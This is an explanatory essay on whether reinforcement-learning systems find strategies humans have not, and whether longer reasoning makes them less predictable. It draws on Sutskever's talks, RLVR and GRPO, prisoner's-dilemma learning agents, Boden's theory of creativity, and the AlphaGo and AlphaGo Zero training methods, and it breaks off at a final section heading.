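# Do systems trained by reinforcement learning find strategies humans have not, and does that make their reasoning unpredictable?

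## The claim that more reasoning means less predictability

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program doesn't need examples to copy, so it can find methods that nobody showed it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, and AI companies now use reinforcement learning to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether language models trained this way also find strategies that people haven't, and about how far anyone can predict what such systems will do.

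Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence Inc, spoke about systems that reason at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on 13 December 2024. He said of such a system, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." He called the deep learning of the previous decade "very predictable" by comparison, because it had mostly replicated human intuition, the sort of judgement a brain makes in a tenth of a second. His one example was chess, where he said the really good programs are "unpredictable to the best human chess players".

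The wording of Sutskever's remarks is fairly certain. A Chinese blog post, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, prints an English transcript of the whole talk, and CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning* separately transcribes the main passage. The two differ only in small words, such as whether "our AIs" or "our models" now have some human intuition. The chess sentence also appears in Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. The Reuters reporter added the example of AlphaGo's surprising 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Sutskever mentioned neither AlphaGo nor reinforcement learning in the passage. The second omission matters because a chess program can be strong through training by reward, brute calculation, or both.

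Sutskever's remark about intuition goes back to an idea from his 2014 work. Biological neurons are slow, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second can involve only a few sequential steps, and an artificial network with ten layers should be able to do it too. He did not explain why that makes such a network predictable. He probably meant that a person's own first reaction is a decent guess at the network's output, and that the guess gets worse once a system strings many such steps together.

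He expected reasoning systems to be less predictable but also to make fewer mistakes. In the same talk, he called current models "strangely unreliable" and said he expected reasoning systems to stop getting confused. When an audience member asked whether reasoning would let models catch their own false statements, he called it "extremely highly plausible".

### The argument in four premises

Sutskever asserted his conclusion and illustrated it with a game. He gave no derivation, and he said openly that he was not claiming to know how or when such systems would arrive. To get from game programs to language models, the argument needs something like these premises, which are a reconstruction:

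1. Game programs trained by reinforcement learning left human play.
2. Reinforcement learning on language models works in a relevantly similar way.
3. What lies outside human practice is hard for humans to foresee.
4. Longer reasoning adds to this.

Much of the material comes from an earlier talk, *Opening Remarks*, which Sutskever gave on 26 February 2023 at the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023). He discussed training methods in order of how well people understand their results. He worried little about imitating labelled human data, as in speech recognition, because people understand the data. He worried more about training on internet text, and pointed to Sydney, an erratic personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that its makers had not intended. He considered reinforcement learning the largest problem because it "is creative". He said AlphaZero had found a new way to play a game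 that people had refined for thousands of years, and that the same method could produce solutions "which we might not be able to understand at all". He then asked what would happen when a system this creative pursued goals in the real world. In asking this, he took for granted that everything else is like games (premise 2).

The premises do not all depend on one another. A chess program can surprise a grandmaster by calculating further ahead, even if a strong human might have chosen each of its moves. So the chess example supports the claim about longer reasoning (premise 4), but it is not evidence about strategies beyond human practice. Someone who rejects the likeness between games and language could still accept a weaker version of Sutskever's conclusion.

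### Learning from people and learning from reward

The difference is easy to see in chess, where Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the usual training of a language model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They first trained models to imitate human games from Lichess, an online chess site, by raising the probability each model gave to the move the human played next. If seven in ten players recapture a pawn in a certain position, a good imitator will give recapturing a probability of about 0.7, whether or not it is the best move.

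A system's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. For the first move of a chess game, a policy might give 0.6 to advancing the king's pawn, 0.3 to advancing the queen's pawn, and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other legal moves.

In a later stage, Shen and colleagues used rewards to train their models on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution, and 0 if it got any move wrong. Training then made the moves in successful attempts more probable. The reward doesn't depend on how popular a move is among humans. If the solution is a queen sacrifice that one player in a thousand would consider, it gets the same reward as an obvious capture would.

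A single score at the end does not show which move earned it. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel, Sutskever described the plain method, which uses the final score as the training signal for every action. He also described a refinement, the value function, which estimates midway how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece already knows that something went wrong and can learn from it before the game ends.

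Self-play removes the human games as well, because the system learns from games against copies of itself. A noughts and crosses program, for example, might start out playing at random. Now and then it gets three in a row by luck, and training makes the moves that led there more common. Its copy plays the same way, so the program now loses unless it blocks, and blocking becomes more common too. Each side's improvement makes the other side's task harder. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes this as a natural curriculum that runs from easy examples to hard ones.

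The strongest board-game programs add look-ahead search. Before choosing a move, the program works through possible continuations and compares the resulting positions. For example, the policy may give most of its probability to taking a pawn, but if the search finds that the opponent could then win the program's queen, the program plays something else. In AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, search picks better moves than the policy would alone, training shifts the policy towards those moves, and the improved policy guides the next round of search. Human play does not constrain this loop once it is running, so the claim that game programs depart from human play is at least mechanically plausible.

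### Reward applied to language

A base model is a language model trained to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. This training is imitation again, on a very large scale. The model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its policy gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it gives most of its probability to "Paris".

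Developers then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which they train the model on problems whose answers a program can check and reward correct answers. If the problem is 17 × 24, the program compares the model's final answer with 408 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure as starting from a base model and reinforcing whatever patterns of reasoning work.

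Most of those patterns appear in the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that a model produces before its answer. For the multiplication above, it might read "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408". *GeoX* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a reference solution teaches the system to imitate every token, while RLVR constrains only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. A model that reached 408 by a bizarre route would earn the same reward.

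The arithmetic of one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how this works. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and solution *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. It can reinforce a correct solution only if the model happens to produce one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) counts among the fundamental limitations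 of RLVR.

Written reasoning also somewhat resembles look-ahead search. Shen and colleagues trained their chess models to write out several possible continuations, in chess moves, before choosing one, and used no separate search program. A language model does something loosely similar in words when it tries an approach to a geometry problem, gives up halfway and starts again. But AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that applies the exact rules of the game, whereas written reasoning is more output from the same policy and can contain mistakes at any step.

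### Why the comparison with games may fail

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) defends the comparison by arguing that a model that explores during training can discover effective strategies for itself, because it is not confined to copying a teacher. The paper cites as evidence DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During training, R1 began to backtrack and re-examine its own work, although nobody rewarded the individual steps.

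The main opposing view is that this training mostly makes existing, human-like solutions more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the reasoning of RLVR-trained models was already available in their base models. Given enough attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. They do not treat R1's backtracking as a counterexample, because other researchers had found similar reflective behaviour in base models.

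Their explanation disputes premise 2, that the two kinds of training are alike. A Go program chooses among at most a few hundred moves per turn, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and may do so thousands of times before it reaches an answer. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and still finished games and won some of them. A language model starting from random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would almost never earn a reward. RLVR therefore has to begin with a base model, whose knowledge of human text makes sensible attempts likely enough for training to work.

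Yue and colleagues argue that the same head start then limits what the model can learn. Text that strays far from what the base model would write is usually nonsense, so it fails the check and training makes it even rarer. The solutions that earn rewards are ones the base model could already write. AlphaGo Zero did not have this restriction because it learned without human games.

This is a good argument, but it shows only that strange solutions are unlikely. GRPO can still produce one, and if it passes the check, training will reinforce it like any other. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that better exploration, or many rounds of interaction with an environment, might produce new reasoning, and they leave open whether much more training with current methods would overtake the base model. They also studied open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters,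 which are small compared with the leading companies' models.

Sutskever has reservations about applying game training to language. In the interview with Patel, he called self-play in which agents compete with each other "too narrow" because it develops skills such as negotiation and strategizing and not much else. He thought related set-ups had found a use, such as rewarding one model for finding mistakes in another's work. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post on his talks, likewise says that self-play has produced novel strategies in games and simulations but has yet to be shown to work outside such closed domains. These reservations weaken any version of the argument that relies on AlphaZero, but they are not a retraction of the claim about reasoning.

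In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described the dispute as still unresolved. Shen and colleagues had found both effects in their chess models. On easy puzzles, training mostly amplified moves the model already favoured, but on some hard ones it raised the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent.

Reinforcement learning can make a model easier to predict in some respects. Zhang and colleagues compared a small base model with its trained counterpart on competition mathematics. Across 16 responses, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average and the trained model in 3.2, consistently opening with "Alright, I have this problem". The thousands of tokens after that opening are harder to predict, and the claim that longer reasoning is less predictable does not depend on whether the model has found new strategies. Multiplying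 two ten-digit numbers takes only steps taught in school, but hardly anyone can give the middle digits of the product without doing the calculation.

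## What it means for a strategy to lie outside the human distribution

Nobody would call long multiplication a strategy beyond human practice, however hard its digits are to guess. Deciding what would count as one starts from the human distribution, which is the range of moves, texts or solutions that people produce, with how often they produce each. A strategy can lie outside it in at least three senses:

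- It is *improbable* if a good model of human behaviour gives it a very low probability.
- It is *unrecorded* if no surviving human game, text or solution contains it.
- It is *out of reach* if a model trained on human data would not produce it in any practical number of attempts.

A strategy can be improbable for human players without being new to them. A queen sacrifice that one chess player in a thousand would choose may well appear in old games, and a program that imitates human play would probably try it within a few thousand attempts. The same program would almost never reproduce, in order, all eighty moves of an 1890 game it had never seen, even though the game is on record and every move in it is ordinary.

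Being unrecorded is the easiest of the three to achieve. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. In each game, they looked for the first move that made the sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their data. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings were unprecedented by move 21, so professionals play an unrecorded sequence in nearly every game.

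Whether a strategy lies outside the human distribution also depends on which humans are counted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017. Libratus sometimes bet far more than the money already in the pot. Top players had avoided such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who made them for no good reason. The bet was improbable for an expert but fairly ordinary for poker players as a whole, though the experts hadn't seen anyone make it with the right hands at the right moments.

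### Why every long text is improbable

A language model's last step uses an exponential function to turn each token's score into a probability, which can be tiny but never zero. (Software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling, but the user can switch that off.) So no text is strictly impossible for the model, and "outside the distribution" has to mean "too improbable", which is also true of every long text.

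Suppose a model writes a 500-token solution and assigns each token a probability of 0.9. The whole solution then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²³, even though no step would surprise anyone.

Human writing is even less probable. Suppose that at each step the model spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 other tokens, and that people choose their words in these proportions. A typical person's text of 500 tokens then departs from the most probable token about 50 times, and each departure has a probability of 0.001. The probability of the whole text is 0.9⁴⁵⁰ × 0.001⁵⁰, or less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. Classifying every text below some fixed probability as "non-human" would therefore exclude nearly everything people write.

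It is more useful to ask whether a text is more surprising than human text usually is. The average surprise per token, in bits, is

*S* = −(1/*n*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

where *n* is the number of tokens. In the example, the smooth solution averages 0.15 bits per token and the typical human text 1.13. A text that averaged 5 bits would look foreign. The smooth solution is unusual too, but because it is too predictable.

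An average can hide a single important step. A token with a probability of one in a million contributes about 20 bits, which raises the average over 500 tokens by only 0.04 bits. Finding the equivalent of a shocking Go move therefore requires checking the most surprising steps as well as the average.

Whether a model can reach a solution in practice depends on the combined probability *p* of all the texts that express a successful solution, which is the model's coverage of the problem. The probability of one exact text is the wrong measure because the same solution can be written in countless ways. Each wording of why 17 × 24 is 408 is very improbable, but a decent model will produce one of them almost every time. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so what is out of reach depends on how many attempts someone can make. If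 *p* is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance. If *p* is 1 in a trillion, the same number of attempts gives a chance of about 1 in 100 million.

### When a system finds what people already knew

Learning programs sometimes find a strategy that nobody showed them but that people had already described. Two experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma are good test cases because the programs had no human games to copy. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Within a round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting. Robert Axelrod's tournaments made one strategy, tit-for-tat, famous around 1980. It cooperates in the first round and then copies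 the other player's last move.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of agents on this game. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its expected score *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent's policy θ₂ were fixed. Their method, LOLA, instead raises *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent's next learning step will make, so the agent takes into account how its own behaviour affects what the opponent learns. Ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and Foerster and colleagues put the probability that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat at 81%, against 21% for ordinary learners.

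Tit-for-tat is within the human distribution in every sense, and it was easy to reach. An agent's policy was five numbers: its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If every number is 0 or 1, there are only 32 policies, and tit-for-tat is one of them. The designers kept the space this small by letting the agents remember only one round.

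*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports a less familiar result. Its program, M-FOS, chooses a whole policy at a time. That policy plays against the opponent's, the opponent learns from the result, and M-FOS chooses again. This happens 100 times, and M-FOS learns to maximise its total score across all the repetitions without any model of how the opponent learns. Against an opponent that always computed its best reply to the next policy, M-FOS averaged −0.71 and came close to a strategy called extortion.

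An extortionist ties the two players' scores together:

own score + 2 = χ × (opponent's score + 2), with χ greater than 1

If χ is 3 and the opponent improves from −2 to −1.8, the extortionist improves from −2 to −1.4. The opponent does best by cooperating, even though most of the gain goes to the extortionist. Tit-for-tat is a limiting case where χ is 1.

Game theorists had published these strategies only a decade earlier. Press and Dyson (2012) describe the discovery in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, an online discussion of their paper. William Press had written a computer search for something else, and it kept crashing because he had wrongly assumed that each player's strategy must affect that player's own score. Freeman Dyson worked out the general equations within a day. Press remarked that the strategies had been "mathematically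 present" ever since Axelrod defined the game. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak added that they had already known of strategies that fix the opponent's score, but not of this much larger family.

If Press's program had not crashed, M-FOS might have found extortion before people did. Dharna and colleagues make much the same point about how narrowly a machine missed discovering it first. M-FOS would have been the same program in that case. Whether a strategy is unrecorded depends on what people have written down by a certain date, so it is weak evidence of what the system can do.

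In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two ways an idea can be new. It is "P-creative" if it is new to the person who has it, and "H-creative" if nobody in history has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but that doesn't make the girl's remark less imaginative.

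Whether a rediscovered strategy counts as new depends on why one asks. Rediscovery is strong evidence that training by reward can find good strategies without examples, and people can check the result against what they already know. It is much weaker evidence that training finds strategies people could not have foreseen, because someone who knew the literature might have predicted the result. Both questions are harder to answer for language models. A model trained on text about Axelrod's tournaments that then plays tit-for-tat has not rediscovered anything, and it is often difficult to establish what a model's training text contained.

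### Actions, plans, concepts and notation

A strategy can be new at several levels, and the prisoner's dilemma experiments separate them. No single action can be new, because players can only cooperate or defect.

The plan M-FOS used against an ordinary learner is a better candidate for a new strategy than extortion is. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the opponent had become fairly cooperative. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one, which kept the opponent swinging between cooperation and defection. M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the opponent −2.14. Extortion alone could not have done this, because the opponent could have averaged at least −2 by always defecting. The plan worked because the opponent learned too slowly to settle on its best reply. However, the plan's parts were all known, and people who have dealt with a partner who alternates between charm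 and betrayal may find it familiar.

M-FOS produced policies that Lu and colleagues recognised as extortion when they plotted the two players' scores and saw nearly a straight line. It did not find the concept of extortion. Press noticed the same limitation in his own work: "The computer could find instances, but not generalize them." The general idea, which covers strategies that nobody has yet played, came from Dyson's equations. A system can use a new strategy without having anything like a concept that would let it, or anyone else, explain the strategy.

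Notation is the medium a system reasons in. In both experiments, the designers fixed it as a handful of probabilities. A language model has more freedom because its written reasoning can be any string of tokens. It might work out 17 × 24 in a shorthand that no person could read, in which case the notation would be new but the arithmetic would be ordinary. It could also combine ordinary English sentences into a plan that nobody has tried. Measuring how surprising each token is would detect the shorthand but miss the plan.

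### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) sorts new ideas by how they come about. *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, such as comparing the heart to a pump. *Exploring* means searching an accepted style of thinking, such as a kind of painting or a theory of molecules, for possibilities its rules already allow. *Transforming* changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Her example is the chemist Kekulé, who had to drop the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

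The M-FOS plan of alternating between known policies looks like combining, and LOLA's route to tit-for-tat looks like exploring. Extortion is harder to classify, because whether a strategy transforms a field depends partly on what people in the field took for granted. For human theorists, extortion arguably took a small transformation, because they had to give up the "obvious" belief that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score. M-FOS had no such belief to give up, so extortion was just another point in the space it was searching.

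Boden admits that the border between exploring and transforming isn't clear-cut. Even a trivial change to a rule allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Language models blur the border further. A model trained only on chemistry from before Kekulé would still have given some tiny probability to the sentence "benzene is a ring", since all the words were available. It could therefore have produced, though very rarely, an idea that was unthinkable for the chemists. But it would have needed some way of checking to pick that sentence out from all the equally improbable nonsense, and it may not have had one.

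### Surprise, error and strength

Surprise depends on the observer. A standard opening trap can surprise a beginner, and so can things that experts know well surprise the experts themselves. Dharna and colleagues report that the LOLA researchers were surprised when their agents arrived at tit-for-tat. The researchers knew the strategy but had not expected this kind of training to lead to it.

Novelty is also easy to achieve if quality doesn't matter. A program that placed Go stones at random would reach positions not found in any recorded human game within a few turns. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to rate professionals' moves, and found that before such programs appeared, moves that broke with precedent were on average worse than other moves. This is why Boden requires a creative idea to be valuable as well as new.

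Finally, a program could beat every professional without playing anything new, just by choosing the right familiar move more often. About 40% of the professional moves in the same data were the ones KataGo would have chosen, and most of those games were played before KataGo existed.

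## How Go programs left human play

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by imitating human players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which Sutskever co-wrote, describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee a few months later worked in much the same way.

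### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. Quanta Magazine (2017) describes the source as 100,000 games by top amateurs. On positions it had not seen, the network correctly predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The best result from other research groups had been about 44%.

DeepMind then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, because training against one fixed opponent might have produced tactics that worked only against that opponent. A win scored +1 and a loss −1, and training used that score as the signal for every move in the game. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

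A separate value network estimates from a position who will win, on a scale from −1 to +1. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so the network memorised games and did badly on new ones. It did much better when trained on 30 million positions from self-play, each taken from a different game.

When it is AlphaGo's turn, a tree search combines these parts. The program runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows one line of play. At every step, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

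*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average score of the simulations that have gone through the move, and *N*(*a*) is the number of those simulations. *P*(*a*) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. "Total visits" counts the simulations through all moves in that position, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The program can therefore choose to simulate a move either because it has scored well or because it has a high prior and few simulations have gone through it yet.

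When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a game played to the end, in which a small, fast policy plays both sides. The program uses this score to update the average for each move that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose a position has only two moves. The familiar one has a prior of 0.9999 and leads to an even game, so its *Q* stays near 0. The strange one has a prior of 0.0001, and its *Q* is also 0 because no simulation has tried it. After *n* simulations of the familiar move, its bonus is *c* × 0.9999 × √*n* / (1 + *n*), while the strange move's bonus is *c* × 0.0001 × √*n*. The strange move's bonus is larger once 1 + *n* passes 9,999, so the search first tries that move after about 10,000 simulations.

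If its first trial scores +0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning, the strange move ranks well above the familiar one (unless *c* is very large). If later trials keep giving that score, nearly every new simulation tries the strange move. After roughly another 10,000 simulations, it has the most visits and AlphaGo plays it. With a prior of 0.01, the search would have first tried it after only about 100 simulations. So the prior mostly determines how soon the search tries a move, and given enough simulations, the scores determine which move AlphaGo plays.

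AlphaGo decided which moves to examine first using a network trained to imitate human players. Silver and colleagues tried replacing it with a stronger copy that had been trained further by self-play, but AlphaGo played worse. They suggest that people consider a varied handful of promising moves, whereas the copy had concentrated on a single best one. The value network, which did much to determine how AlphaGo scored positions, was better when it learned from the self-play copy's games.

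### Move 37

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press on it from above. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, says in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, and some players thought the person placing the stones for the program had made a mistake.

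The move surprised DeepMind's own staff. Marc Lanctot watched from the London office, where a colleague who knew both Go and the program was explaining the game. The colleague said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be.

At the end of the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that, based on its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui later said in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the number came from AlphaGo's calculations. It is presumably the prior from the network trained to imitate humans, which would make it a model's estimate rather than a count of games. That network learned from amateurs, so its estimate could be inaccurate for top professionals.

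A probability of one in 10,000 is also less unusual than it sounds. If ten plausible moves share 99% of the probability, the other 240 legal moves average about 1 in 24,000 each. Hardly anyone would play most of the legal moves in a Go position, and nearly all of those moves are bad.

Move 37 was apparently good as well as improbable. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called it critical to winning the game and Silver called it brilliant, though both had an interest in saying so. An Young-gil, a professional of the second-highest rank, was more reserved, calling it "rare and intriguing", according to Scientific American.

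Lee won the fourth game after a surprising move of his own, the 78th, which DeepMind gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance. Humans can therefore find moves that a model of human play considers improbable. Brilliant moves are also hard to tell from blunders at the time. AlphaGo won the fifth game, and *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes one of its early moves in that game as an apparent mistake that might have been a creative new idea.

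### How much came from search and how much from learning

If the human-imitating network gave move 37 a prior of about 1 in 10,000, the search must have outweighed that prior. The search usually depends on accurate scoring of positions, though it can find a win that relies on a long forced sequence even when the scoring is crude. Move 37 does not seem to have relied on such a sequence. An hour later, the people watching in London still couldn't tell how the game would go, and Silver describes the benefit as a pattern of stones that formed in the middle of the board. So the value network's evaluation of whole-board positions, learned from self-play, probably mattered a great deal.

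The value network's contribution can't be cleanly separated from that of search. For the match with Lee, DeepMind trained the network on fast games that AlphaGo had played against itself using search, and repeated the process several times. The network had therefore learned from the results of many earlier searches before the match began.

Search can also find moves that people miss but recognise as good when they see them. Silver and colleagues show AlphaGo's calculations for one position from an informal game with Fan Hui. The program's main line predicted one reply, but Fan Hui played another. In his comments after the game, he preferred the predicted reply.

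### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe giving it the rules, the scoring system, the board's grid layout and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position produces an equivalent one. Its single network outputs both move probabilities **p** and a value *v*. The network started with random settings, so at first it played at random.

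The training loop has three steps:

1. The current best network plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, and the share of visits each move receives becomes its search probability π.
2. The program stores every position together with its search probabilities and the eventual winner *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
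3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), plus a small penalty on large network weights.

The first term of the loss pushes the value towards the actual result, and the second pushes the move probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.01, but 800 of the 1,600 simulations go through it. Its search probability is then 0.5, and training raises the network's probability towards that. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with this move ranked near the top and can use its simulations to explore what happens afterwards. Silver compared the process to "a million mini-discoveries, one after another" in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019).

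With only 1,600 simulations, the search would never try the strange move in the two-move example. DeepMind therefore mixed random noise into the priors for moves from the current position, with the network's probabilities weighted at 75% and the noise at 25%. The search can then occasionally try any move, and still reject it if it scores badly. Each new network also plays 400 games against the current one and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them.

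After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and this network beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Earlier that year, Master had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

Master is relevant to the comparison with language models because it had the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games. Yue and colleagues argue that starting from human text limits what reinforcement learning can add to a language model, but Master still became much stronger than human players. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master doesn't prove that the human games were a handicap, since Master also used hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero did not.

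AlphaGo Zero also gives a rough measure of how much search adds during play. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played its network's most probable move. The network was still a very strong player without search, rated close to the 3,144 of the whole program that had beaten Fan Hui, but search added more than 2,000 points. Some of the network's own strength also came from search, because it had learned by copying its own searches.

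### How often its moves matched professional moves

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's networks with a network of the same design trained on human games. Using professional games, they measured how often each network's most probable move matched the professional's, and its error in predicting who won. A block is a group of layers, so a 40-block network is about twice as deep as a 20-block one.

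| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting moves and worse at predicting winners. In the text of their preprint, Silver and colleagues write that it was better at predicting winners. They probably meant "moves", because the next sentence treats the network's better move prediction as already established.

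AlphaGo Zero's network matched human moves less often than a human-trained network of the same size, by 5.3 percentage points, or about one move in twenty. The human-trained network, which had learned from amateur games, matched 60.4% of moves in amateur games it had not seen and 54.3% in professional games, a slightly larger gap. By this measure, AlphaGo Zero departed from human play about as much as professionals differed from amateurs.

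The measure is crude, though. In many positions, any competent player will make the same obvious move, such as saving a large group of stones from capture. In others, several moves are about equally good, so even two professionals might choose differently. Without knowing how often two professionals would agree, we cannot tell whether 49% is low. The figures are also for the networks without search, and a single move like the 37th would barely change an average over whole games.

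The 40-block network matched more professional moves than the 20-block one, so getting stronger did not mean moving steadily away from human play. The 40-block network was both larger and trained for longer, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the rise. A plausible explanation is that professionals already played many of the best moves, and the stronger network made fewer of the mistakes that had set the weaker one apart from them.

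The results on predicting winners are more surprising, because the self-play networks did better than the human-trained one without ever having seen a human game. All three did better than treating every position as even, which would give an error of 0.25 on the scale Silver and colleagues use in their charts. To stop the human-trained network memorising results, DeepMind had given its errors about winners only a hundredth of the usual weight in training, so the comparison was not quite fair to it.

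Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". It beat a player trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training, even though it matched fewer human moves. This shows that a stronger program can play less like humans, but a program that only made fewer ordinary mistakes would produce the same pattern. The moves AlphaGo Zero made in the corners are better evidence that its strategy was different.

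### What it rediscovered and what it dropped

Joseki are standard sequences of corner moves that are considered good for both sides. Silver and colleagues tracked five that professionals use, and all five appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play during its three days of training. The corner sequence it played most often changed over that time. After 10 hours it was a weak one. After 47 hours it was a version of the three-three invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point on the third line from each edge, and professionals often played that version too. Later the program favoured a variation that professionals did not know.

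Silver goes further in his account for Dharna and colleagues, saying that the system found all the joseki humans played and then discarded some. The AlphaGo Zero paper documents only five, and it dates each discovery from the first time the sequence occurred, which is a low bar in millions of games. The switch to a new variation is stronger evidence because it concerns what the program played most. AlphaGo Zero used the human sequence heavily before replacing it, so its departure from human play can't be explained by a failure to find that sequence.

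AlphaGo Zero at first developed much as a human player does. After three hours of training, it tried greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. But it learned ladders only much later. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a stone and the other keeps extending it, often in a zigzag across the whole board. People learn ladders in their first lessons, since they can follow the diagonal by eye and see whether another stone is in the way. This may be harder for a network that judges the outcome from patterns on the board and a limited search, because the result depends on a stone far away. Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising but don't explain it. Someone who predicted the program's progress from what human beginners find easy would have got this wrong.

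### Professional play moved too

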